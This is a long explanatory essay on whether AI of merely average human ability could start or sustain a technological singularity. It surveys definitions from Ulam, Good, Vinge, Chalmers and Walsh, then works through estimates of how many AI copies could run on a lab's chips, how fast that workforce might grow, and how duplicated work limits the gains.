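# Could a technological singularity start from AI of average human ability?

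## What "singularity" and "average human intelligence" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before. In most accounts, the main cause is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all fields. In these accounts, people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine builds a more intelligent one, and so on until people no longer control events.

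There may be another route, because AI is software, and anyone with enough computers can copy software and run it fast. A company whose AI was no smarter than an ordinary adult could still run a great many copies of it to work on AI research and other tasks. Whether that could start a singularity, or even complete one, depends mostly on facts about computing, research and economics. It also depends on how people define "singularity" and "average human intelligence", and neither term has a settled definition.

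### Three definitions of the singularity

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In one sentence of *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and the changes in how people live. This progress seemed to Ulam to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam does not record which of them used the word first or what they thought would cause the break. The sentence contains nothing about thinking machines or how intelligent they would have to be.

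In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His definition requires a machine that far outdoes everyone at every intellectual activity. Writers now tend to use the phrase more broadly, for any rapid escalation of AI capability driven by AI systems that help build better AI systems. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes cases by what the AI has to improve (software alone, software and chip technology, or chip production as well).

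Good briefly considered and dismissed a machine of ordinary ability. B. V. Bowden had told British television viewers in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine capable only of "ordinary intellectual attainments" would be uneconomical, but guessed that for double the money it could be ultraintelligent. He was imagining a single enormous piece of hardware, and roughly estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. With software, the only expense of a second copy is the computing power to run it, so the economic reason for skipping the ordinary level has mostly gone. Good may still be right that ordinary and ultraintelligent machines are close together.

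Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the singularity famous. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. The text people quote is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, but Vinge himself considered superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", without which there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

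On that definition, AI of average human ability cannot start a singularity, because whatever it brought about would not count as one. This follows from the definition alone, so we learn nothing about the world from it.

Even the stipulation is less strict than it looks, because Vinge's category of "weak superhumanity" covers a human-equivalent mind that simply thinks very fast. An ordinary mind running at a million times human speed would qualify, although Vinge thought strong superhumanity a better guide to what comes afterwards. The glut he describes also belongs to a rather particular future. Both times he sketches a world without superhumanity, he refers to the same book by Gunther Stent, and in the longer sketch progress stops because people fail to automate the design work that better hardware needs. A world with millions of human-level AI workers is different, because design work would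 be among the first tasks their owners gave them.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more useful distinction between an intelligence explosion and a general economic or technological speed-up, which he says people now often call a singularity too. His example of a speed-up is economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy staffed by software emulations of human brains. Output in that economy doubles within months, but no agent in the model is smarter than an existing person.

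Yudkowsky describes two outcomes. In an "intelligence combustion", AIs do a growing share of the world's mental work, and growth gradually speeds up until the doubling time is between a month and a year. (He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but admits that Hanson had not confirmed it.) In an "intelligence explosion", one system rewrites its own software or gets far more hardware, and improves faster than anyone can follow. Someone can believe in the combustion and think the explosion a fantasy, so separate names let people argue about which would happen, though, as Yudkowsky writes, "Choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality".

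These differences persist in the later literature. A 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, associates the intelligence explosion with Good, the "event horizon" with Vinge, and accelerating change with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The core claim of the accelerating-change school is that technological progress speeds up further progress, as it has supposedly done for thousands of years without AI.

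At least one writer, Lance Eliot, who works on AI and law, does not require superintelligence for a singularity. His *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020) lists three things people call the singularity: AI that reaches human intelligence, AI that surpasses it, and an intelligence explosion. He accepts the first as sufficient, reasoning that people could replicate human-level AI all over the globe and that its effects might be just as large. He presents this as a reasonable assumption and does not try to show it. People in the industry have since used the term loosely too. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described it as part of one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. This is much closer to von Neumann's sense of the term than to Vinge's, and von Neumann's sense is the one that leaves open whether AI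 of average ability could start a singularity.

### Starting and running

The question has two parts. The first is whether the process can start with AI of average human ability, and the second is whether it can continue until the world is transformed without any AI exceeding that level.

Writers on the singularity often specify either how intelligent the AI must be at the start or whether it must then surpass humans, but not both. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist sceptical of the idea, takes the singularity to begin when people build a machine "of sufficient intelligence" to redesign itself. Its intelligence then grows exponentially, far beyond the human range. This rules out a singularity that stays at human level but doesn't specify the starting level. Walsh himself complains about this gap, asking whether the level to exceed is some sort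 of average intelligence or that of the smartest human ever. Good's definition requires a machine that surpasses every human from the start, while von Neumann's remark leaves both questions open.

The answers can differ. Suppose that a very large number of AIs of average ability speed up AI research, and that after two years the result is a system better than any human researcher. The process started at the average level but did not stay there, and from then on it matches the usual superintelligence scenario.

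In a second case, AI stays at the level of an ordinary adult for a decade, because something blocks further progress or governments forbid it, while the cost of running each copy keeps falling. Billions of artificial workers join the economy, and output begins to double every year. This process runs at average level and doesn't involve Vinge's superhumanity, unless speed alone counts. In a third case, the decisive advance might come from human experts, or from a narrow system that is brilliant at one thing and useless at the rest, while ordinary AI workers only spread the results through the economy. The process would then run at average level without having started there.

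Different evidence bears on each question. Starting a singularity depends on whether AI of modest ability can do work that makes the next AI better. Keeping it running depends on whether more, faster and cheaper workers can keep making up for the lack of better ones. A person could reasonably think that such AI could start a singularity but not sustain it.

### Average, expert and best

Average human level is the ability of an ordinary adult across mental tasks. This level is hard to specify because adults specialise. An electrician with average test scores knows things about wiring that a brilliant philologist does not. Expert ability is what years of training add to a person's general ability, and it covers one field or a few. Only a handful of people at a time have the best human ability in a field, and no one has it in every field. A machine that matched the best person at each task would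 therefore have a combination of abilities that no person has ever had.

This leaves two readings of "AI of average human ability". On the weaker reading, the AI does each task about as well as an adult who has never studied it. Such an AI would be no use to a laboratory, because an adult who has never studied machine learning cannot improve a machine-learning algorithm. On the stronger reading, the AI can learn an occupation about as well as an ordinary adult can. Walsh points out that intelligence, at least in people, depends partly on years of experience and training, and an ordinary adult with that experience and training does skilled work. The stronger reading is more interesting because one copy's training could serve for all the others.

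An AI is research-capable if it can do the work of a professional AI researcher, whatever its level at other tasks. Much of the dispute over whether a singularity could start from AI of average human ability is about how far above average an AI must be to be research-capable, and whether one that has learned what is in the textbooks must be above average at all.

IQ does not work as a measure of machine intelligence, because an IQ score is a person's rank among people, written as a quantity. Test-makers set a population's average score at 100 and spread the other scores so that 115 is better than about 84 percent of people and 130 is better than about 98 percent. Someone who scores 130 does not have 30 percent more intelligence than someone who scores 100. If everyone became twice as good at the tests overnight, the average would still be 100 once the test-makers had reset the scale. Walsh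 notes that without this normalisation, scores have risen gradually over the past century, a drift known as the Flynn effect.

IQ scores rank people against one another, so they can't measure a machine that is better than all of them. The top rank among eight billion people corresponds to a score of about 195, and a higher score refers to nobody. The tests also have a maximum score. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. Few would call that superintelligence. A test score is informative about a person because people who do well on one sort of puzzle tend to do well on others. This may not hold for a machine, which may have practised on thousands of similar puzzles and still be very bad at a closely related job.

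The lack of an agreed scale for intelligence directly affects the singularity debate. Walsh observes that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale chosen. A score that goes 1, 2, 4, 8 grows exponentially, but its base-two logarithm goes 0, 1, 2, 3, which is linear growth. He adds that even exponential growth is not a mathematical singularity, a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. To get around the problem of scale, he makes the strong assumption that some appropriate and reasonable scale exists.

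Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to hit narrow targets in many different fields without wasting resources. He concedes that this definition may be the wrong one to use here, and that it may be wiser to reason about growth in observable quantities. That seems right, because we can measure hours of work, the cost of a finished task and the months between one AI system and its successor without deciding how intelligent the machine is.

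A further difficulty is that no AI has had a human profile of abilities. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could do nothing else. Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, are much broader but still uneven. A model can hold a conversation in dozens of languages, which hardly any adult can do, but it does not ordinarily learn from its own work. If a user explains something to it on Monday, it no longer has the explanation on Tuesday unless the surrounding software has saved a note and shows it to the model again. A new office worker of ordinary ability would remember the explanation without trying.

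An AI whose results averaged out at the level of an ordinary adult would probably be far above that level at some tasks and well below it at others. People all have much the same kind of brain and spend childhood using it on everything at once, whereas a model's abilities depend on what its developers can supply in bulk. Developers have plenty of text, computer code and mathematics with checkable answers, but very few records of things like someone running a small shop for a year and learning from the mistakes. So there may never be a day on which AI reaches average human ability. Eliot raises the same problem for superintelligence, since there are no agreed criteria for telling it from human-level AI that only seems superintelligent.

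### Training, computing power and efficiency

Training is the stage when a developer's computers use large amounts of data and practice tasks to adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. This takes a great deal of computing, but the developer pays for it once and can then copy the trained model freely.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model after training. It limits how many copies can work at once, so a company with software that does a researcher's job might have enough chips to run only a few thousand copies.

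Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability. If training efficiency doubles, the same chips can produce an equally capable model in half the time. If running the model takes half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies. That would double the AI workforce without making any copy more intelligent, so efficiency matters a great deal to whether a singularity could proceed while AI ability stays fixed.

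The most convenient single number for a model's level of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, so models from different years can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The index is good for seeing whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, but it has some of the same problems as IQ. Its unit is a convention, two models with the same score can be good at different things, and no point on it corresponds to an ordinary adult.

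## What level of ability could start the process

An AI can start an intelligence explosion only if it can help build a better AI. Ordinary adults can't do that, at least not without years of training, so it seems odd to expect a machine of average human ability to do it. The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion avoids this difficulty by starting with a machine that is more capable than any human.

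### Good's argument

Good reasoned that a machine better than everyone at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and so on. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so by definition Good's machine does it better than people do. But it doesn't immediately follow that the machine could design something better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills this gap by pointing out that people designed the first such machine. If it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than the best machine they could design, and therefore something better than itself.

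Once the gap is filled, the argument requires much less of the machine than Good assumed. The machine only has to be better at designing machines than its own designers were, even if it is worse than a child at everything else.

The endless repetition is harder to justify. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind the idea of a singularity lack support.

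In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers retells a teacher's parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers replies that we may not be able to train a superteacher in the first place, and that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, perhaps because brains have limited capacity. A defender of Good can say that machines differ from brains here, but the logic of the argument doesn't establish that claim about machines.

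Good had set the bar lower in earlier work. In 1959, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote only that the machine had to be "good enough" to be put to work on designing a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but "the baby Newton and better" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People would educate this machine and teach it how it was constructed before asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. Newton's ability was well above average, but it was still that of one person with particular gifts.

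In the same essay, Good considered the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. Under such a ceiling, machines might never have more than "a modicum of intelligence" together with an enormous memory, and most of what they wrote or composed would look uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He expected these machines to transform scientific research and trading but not to cause an intelligence explosion, and said that the main hope for one would then be specially bred men and women. This case is close to AI that stays at ordinary human ability, but Good was again imagining giant machines, perhaps one American and one Russian, rather than large numbers of copies.

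### From average to better than anyone

Chalmers starts his version of the argument from a much lower level of ability. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within further decades, provided that no disaster, loss of interest or deliberate ban prevents it. He also stipulates that running a mind faster does not by itself make it more intelligent, so a speeded-up ordinary person would not count as AI+.

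This looks like an argument that AI of average human ability is enough to start an intelligence explosion. But an average person can't design AI, so it isn't obvious why a machine of average intelligence should lead to one that surpasses everybody.

Chalmers argues that if people can easily improve the method they used to make an AI of average human ability, they will soon make a more intelligent one, without the first AI having to do anything. He calls such a method extendible. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible because, as he says, better sex doesn't lead to genius babies. Copying a brain into software isn't obviously extendible either, since beyond a certain point, making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning, in which a program acquires its abilities from data, probably is extendible, because its developers can improve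 the learning algorithm or train for longer.

He words the crucial premise as "we will have the capacity to extend the method", where "we" means people. On this argument, human engineers take AI from average ability to beyond the ablest person, much as they took it from nothing to average. The average machine is evidence that their method works, but it doesn't cause the next improvement. The recursive process, in which machines design better machines, begins only once AI+ exists.

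He allows one exception. Emulated human brains running on fast hardware, or in large clusters, might create AI+ much sooner than people could without them. In this case human-level AI would do the research, but whoever ran the emulations would presumably copy good researchers rather than adults chosen at random.

The gap between average and best human ability is also a problem for Chalmers's argument. He says it follows from the definition of an extendible method that extending it will yield AI+. But by that definition, extending the method only has to produce systems more intelligent than the current one, and a machine slightly above average is still far below the ablest person. When the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit, Chalmers replied that this step needs only a small, finite extension. That is true only if the range from average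 to best is small. Good thought it was, since he expected to get from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton for a small percentage of the cost.

Whether the range of human ability is small depends on what one measures. Chalmers contrasts Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, with an average human. He calls the difference in their design capacity relatively small, but says it results in "the difference between a computer and nothing of importance". He uses the example to show that slightly better designers can produce far better designs, which supports his case for what happens after AI+. But the example also counts against starting the process with average designers, because the average designer in it produces nothing of importance.

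### Walsh's objections

Chalmers mentions improving the learning algorithm, and Walsh asks why this should be likely to happen soon. Walsh wrote in 2016 that progress in machine learning had not been especially fast or easy, and that an algorithm often reaches a level of performance on a task that no amount of adjustment can improve.

Events since then favour Chalmers on this point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. This is a gain in efficiency, not ability, but developers can use the training time saved to train a better model. People did most of the improving for most of this period, so the gain also fits Chalmers's "we".

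Walsh makes a more general objection, which he calls the meta-intelligence argument. He thinks people who expect a singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. A system that learns to understand texts or prove mathematical identities need not be able to improve the learning algorithm it used. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, made computers much better at recognising speech, but this did not improve deep learning itself. Walsh sees the same in people, who can get better at a particular task much more easily than they can get better at learning in general.

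An AI that is as good as most people at most things could easily be hopeless at machine learning, even if it were skilled at translation or bookkeeping. This is a good objection to the idea that average AI would improve itself. It doesn't work against Chalmers's step from average AI to AI+, because in his argument people do the improving.

Improving a learning algorithm is itself a task, one that engineers do for a living with varying skill. A machine could learn it as it learns other tasks, and then the ability to do a task and the ability to improve the machine would be the same ability. Unlike a person, who can't edit her own brain to learn faster, an AI with access to its own training code can change a few lines and run a test overnight to see if the change helped, either on itself or on a copy.

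Walsh also objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. He is arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that human-level AI would lead quickly to greater-than-human AI. Walsh sees human intelligence as one part of a long spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice. Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they had believed, and Walsh expects people to learn the same about their intelligence from AI. He accepts that there may be a tipping point but sees no reason for it to be at the human level.

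Some people argue that humans are special because only they can design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes what it needs to show, namely that people are intelligent enough to build a machine intelligent enough to start a singularity. They may not be, a possibility Chalmers calls "failure of takeoff". Chalmers also agrees that the process need not, in principle, start at the human level. A system with far less overall intelligence than a person could start it if it had the specific capacity to improve itself or design better successors, though he knows of no clear practical case apart from people.

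A more practical reason to care about the human level is that people already make progress in AI research. An AI that can do some of a researcher's work therefore adds to a process that is known to work, whether or not human intelligence is a special point in nature. On this view, the level that matters is the ability to do that particular job.

### Fit to work in a laboratory

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) sets one absolute requirement for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad range of mental abilities that people have, to start an intelligence explosion. The AGI must be smart enough to understand its own design. Some humans will be able to understand that design, since humans will have built it, but perhaps not everyone could.

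A system might have enough general intelligence to work as a general household servant and still be no use in an AI laboratory. Loosemore and Goertzel expect "just growth as usual" from such a system, because progress would still depend on how deeply and how fast humans can think. They say the intelligence explosion would start when a sufficiently well-qualified AGI "turns up for work" at a research laboratory.

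A machine of average human ability couldn't do AI research, but the claim that it would lead only to "growth as usual" may go too far. If a company sold a hundred million robot servants, it could spend the profits on chips and researchers, and AI would then improve faster even though the robots did no research. This feedback loop is economic and works quite differently from one in which AI does the research.

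Loosemore and Goertzel then set a much higher requirement, saying that a proper AGI has to be able to compete with the best that the human intellect can achieve. Their argument doesn't support this. If progress is limited by how much thinking humans can do, a machine that takes over part of the thinking helps a little, even if it is only as good as a middling researcher. Laboratories employ many people who are not the best in the world, presumably because their work is useful.

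Requiring AI to be "as good as the best" would make sense if progress depended on a few exceptional insights and everyone else filled in the details. A thousand competent engineers might never think of an idea that one brilliant colleague would. Speeding them up might not help either, if Walsh is right that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. The dispute over whether AI must meet that standard or only be "fit to work in a laboratory" is therefore about how research makes progress.

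AI researchers also don't work alone. In Chalmers's more formal version of the argument, the first designer in the chain is "us", but no one person could build a modern AI system from scratch. People do it in large groups, with textbooks, software libraries and chips that other people made. An AI would have to be better than any human to do the whole job alone, but it would only have to do useful work as part of a team.

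### Which abilities matter

Chalmers's formal version also has the advantage of avoiding the word "intelligence". He replaces it with any capacity G that amplifies itself, and suggests programming ability as a candidate. Let G(x) be system x's programming ability, and let G′(x) be the highest programming ability that x can give to a system it creates. An explosion in G requires that whoever starts the chain can create a better programmer than themselves, so that G′ is greater than G, and that from then on, a system with more G has at least proportionately more G′.

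Suppose people can write a program that is 10 percent better at programming than they are. That program can then write one at least 10 percent better than itself, and after 49 generations programming ability has risen more than a hundredfold. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, ability never gets much more than 21 percent above where it started. Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity.

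People usually care about something other than G, such as the ability to do science, make weapons or be happy. Chalmers calls this H, and it rises with G only if the two are related. An explosion in programming ability might greatly advance physics without increasing happiness. He leaves open how strong such connections are, but suspects that enough abilities are connected to make any explosion interesting.

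Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction in an economic model of AI progress. "Narrow" capabilities are those that help improve AI algorithms, and "broad" capabilities are those that matter to the wider economy. Better algorithms improve both kinds, but in this part of the model only narrow capabilities feed back into better algorithms.

They express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Algorithmic progress speeds up by itself, with no extra researchers or chips, if

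*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Here *a* is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate of further improvement, *b* is the effect of narrow capabilities on that rate, and *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities do not appear in the condition, so the sum would be the same even if an AI were average or worse at everything an employer outside the AI industry would pay for.

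A runaway improvement in algorithms might leave the rest of the economy largely unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if training alone is enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, while a shortage of suitable data holds it back in other practical work. They note that computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

Dividing abilities this cleanly is a strong simplification. AI tends to improve fastest where answers are easy to check, which includes much of mathematics, most programming, and improving algorithms. A laboratory trying to automate only its own research would probably also produce an AI that is good at mathematics. Progress on tasks that are easy to check may also make AI better at work that is harder to check.

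Abilities can be too narrow, however. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary stages, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If it cuts the computing power for that stage to a tenth, the total falls from 100 units to 55, so efficiency rises about 1.8 times. Even if that stage needed no computing power, the other would still use 50 units, so efficiency can never more than double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", an acceleration that stops when the neglected part becomes the bottleneck. Acceleration also stops when a process is already near its natural limit. For example, code that gets half of the possible work out of a chip can become at most twice as efficient.

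### An average machine that could do research

Suppose we test an AI on ten kinds of work and rank it against adults in general. It does better than 99 percent of them at programming and at running machine-learning experiments, but this only makes it about as good as a professional, since most adults can do neither. It does better than 45 percent at six everyday tasks, such as writing a letter of complaint, planning a holiday or explaining a news story to a neighbour. It does better than only 10 percent at running a small shop and at learning an unfamiliar job over several months. Its average rank is just under 49 out of 100, slightly below the middle. Averaging ranks is crude, but this AI is not exceptional by any ordinary standard. Quite a few human programmers probably have a similar profile.

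Now the AI's owner asks it to reduce the computing power that training uses, a task that doesn't involve running a shop. It reads the training code and rewrites a part that needlessly repeats a calculation. It trains a small model to check that the result is as good as before, then keeps the change. Suppose this saves 10 percent. The laboratory can now do about 11 percent more training on the same chips, so its next model is a little better, including at programming, and may find the next saving sooner.

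This is a favourable example, because the AI can test the result quickly and with few resources. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with this kind of work and less with designing new model architectures (the basic layout of a model), where testing an idea takes a lot of resources. Researchers then have to judge in advance which ideas to try, a skill they call taste. If the AI's taste is no better than an ordinary person's, human researchers will still have to choose, and their time could limit progress however many experiments the AI could run. The loop would exist but might be too weak to keep speeding up by itself.

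An AI with only an untrained adult's abilities would not help start an intelligence explosion. One that can learn any occupation as well as an ordinary adult might start one, depending on how much of AI research an ordinary adult could learn. With a few years of training, many people could probably learn to fix code, prepare data and run experiments that someone else designed, but far fewer would ever invent a better learning algorithm. The case is strongest for AI whose abilities are average overall but which is as good as a professional at the few that improve AI. This kind of AI is also the most likely to exist, since developers can choose which abilities to train and have good reason to begin with those used in their own work.

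## How far numbers and speed can replace ability

A single AI that could do a researcher's job would change very little, because using it would be like hiring one more person. The case for a singularity starting from AI of average ability relies on a laboratory running a huge number of copies. Simple arithmetic gives the number of copies, but estimating how much progress they would produce is much harder.

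### From chips to workers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Each token takes computation, so the computing power a company has for running its models limits how many tokens they can produce per second. Dividing that limit by the tokens per second that one copy needs gives the number of copies that can work at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's chips can produce 10 million tokens a second and that one AI worker needs 10 tokens a second. That is roughly ten times as fast as most people type, but the worker also has to think in tokens. The company can then run 1 million copies. Each copy works all 168 hours of the week, as many hours as 4.2 people with 40-hour weeks, so together the copies match the hours of 4.2 million people. Not all of those hours would be useful, because copies would spend some of them waiting for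 experiments to finish or for instructions.

The company could also choose speed over numbers. If each copy gets 100 tokens a second, the same chips run only 100,000 copies, but each finishes a year's work in a little over five weeks. These figures assume that the total amount of work stays the same, but chips usually produce fewer tokens in total when they serve a few fast copies than when they serve many slow ones. Speed is worth this loss when each step of a project depends on the one before, since ten people can't do the ten steps of a proof at the same time.

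Copying a model also saves a lot of training time. If a job takes a person four years to learn, training a million people takes 4 million person-years, whereas the company trains its model only once. If one copy later finds a better way to do something, the others benefit only when the company passes on a note or trains a new version, but that is still far quicker than teaching a million people.

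The 10 tokens a second is the least certain number in this illustration. Models often do better on hard problems if they write out a long chain of reasoning first. If research took each worker 1,000 tokens of reasoning a second, the company would have 10,000 workers instead of a million.

### How quickly the workforce could grow

A company can run more copies of an AI when it buys more chips or when each copy becomes cheaper to run. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. Multiplying the two gives an "AI population" that grows 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. As evidence for the falling cost, they point out that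 GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from late 2022, initially cost $20 per million tokens, and that a better model cost about four cents less than three years later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask what would happen in the ten years after AI matched the research effort of all human researchers. In their conservative scenario, a power shortage has stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own development. Every year, inference compute still doubles and efficiency rises 2.5 times, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times over the decade. (A later passage puts the low estimate at ten billion times, which doesn't fit with fivefold growth.) In their aggressive scenario, training runs keep growing and AI speeds up its own development, so research effort grows 25 times a year, or about a hundred trillion times over the decade.

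The conservative scenario is closer to the question of fixed ability, because most of its growth could come from more and cheaper copies. But it is not especially cautious, because companies would need inference compute equivalent to a thousand times as many chips while power is too scarce for larger training runs. This is possible because a company can spread inference over many sites more easily than a single training run, but it would still take a lot of electricity. The scenario also starts with AI that can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, so it shows how fast a workforce might multiply once the workers are good enough, but not whether workers of ordinary ability would be.

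Forethought calculates that a ten-million-fold increase in research effort would produce a little over three hundred years' worth of technological development in ten years, an average speed-up of about thirty times. Progress speeds up much less than effort grows because later discoveries take more work than earlier ones, and researchers working at the same time get in each other's way.

### Duplicated work

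If a laboratory doubles its staff, some of the new people will try things their colleagues are already trying. Economists represent this duplication with an exponent, λ (lambda), in equations for the growth of knowledge. With everything else held fixed, the rate of progress is proportional to *L*^λ, where *L* is the amount of research labour. If λ is 1, twice the labour gives twice the progress. A thousand times the labour gives about 32 times the progress if λ is 0.5, and about 8 times if λ is 0.3. To go ten times as fast, a laboratory needs 100 times the labour at λ = 0.5 and more than 2,000 times at λ = 0.3.

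Nobody has measured λ for a workforce of AI copies, and it could be higher or lower than for people. Copies of the same model tend to have the same idea first, so a company that gives a thousand of them the same problem may get the same idea from each. But the company can also assign each copy a different problem and keep every result, including the failures, in a record that all of them can search. Human researchers in rival laboratories can't coordinate like this, and they rarely publish failed experiments.

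Speed avoids some of the duplication, because one researcher who works ten times as fast knows what she has already tried, while ten researchers may not know what the others are trying. A company with spare chips might get more research done by running its AI copies faster than by adding copies, unless the copies would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

Even the pessimistic figure, an eightfold increase in the rate of progress, would fit eight years of AI research into one, at least until the remaining discoveries became harder. Duplicated work therefore reduces the benefit of adding many workers but does not eliminate it. The calculation assumes that the additional workers are as good as the existing ones.

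### Trading quality for quantity

Cunningham and colleagues have a formula for comparing a few good AI researchers with many worse ones. They take the effective amount of AI labour to be

*C*^γ × *K*.

*K* is the inference compute that the researchers run on, so if each copy uses the same amount of compute, *K* is proportional to the number of copies. *C* is the capability of the model, and γ (gamma) is the weight of capability relative to numbers. *C* is defined as *e*^ECI, so each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) multiplies *C* by about 2.718. With *C* defined this way, existing estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3.

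With these values, a model that scores one point lower on the index needs 16 to 35 percent more copies to do the same amount of work. The effect compounds, so a model 15 points lower needs *e*^(15γ) times as many copies, or about 10 to 90 times as many. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The 4.2 million workers in the illustration above would do as much work as 47,000 to 440,000 workers who scored 15 points higher, and a workforce of either size would be very useful to any AI laboratory.

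These estimates are weak, as Cunningham and colleagues themselves say. The source is a 2023 Epoch AI report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson on how far a developer can reduce the computation needed to train a model by using more to run it. Models have changed a lot since then. The value of γ is also one study's result divided by another's, and the two studies used different tasks and different generations of models.

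Another problem is that the formula allows enough copies to make up for any lack of ability. By the same arithmetic, between 1,800 and 3.3 million copies of a model 50 points lower could match the stronger model, even if the weaker one couldn't understand the task at all. Cunningham and colleagues use the formula to work out the effect of a small improvement in capability, which is much safer than applying it to a gap of 15 points or more. The range of 10 to 90 copies is best read as applying to work that the weaker model can already do, but less often or less well.

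Forethought notes that exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their peers. A few hundred ordinary researchers could replace one of them only if she produces more of the same kind of results they do, rather than ideas none of them would ever have.

### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh argues that faster hardware doesn't by itself make anything more intelligent. His example, adapted from one of Vinge's, is a dog that thinks faster but is still unlikely to play chess. He also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

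Walsh's example is persuasive because a dog could never learn the rules of chess. An ordinary adult can learn to fix slow training code, and given a hundred years she would probably find many improvements, even if she never invented a new learning algorithm. The example therefore rules out less than Walsh suggests, because it applies only to the parts of AI research that an ordinary mind could never do.

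In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) argues that if a mind speeds up but its surroundings do not, it has more time to think about each observation, so it should make better decisions. But it also gets fewer observations per hour of its own thinking, and there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from limited information. He adds that many AI algorithms give better answers with more computing power, but on realistic learning problems they usually level off before reaching the best answer.

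To a researcher who thought a hundred times as fast as a person, a one-day experiment would feel like a wait of more than three months. She could use the time to plan the next experiment carefully or to work on something else. But eventually she would have learned all she could from the existing results, and after that only faster experiments would help.

### Many attempts at one problem

The easiest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and let each try separately, a method researchers have studied as repeated sampling. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *s*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a better than 99 percent chance in 500.

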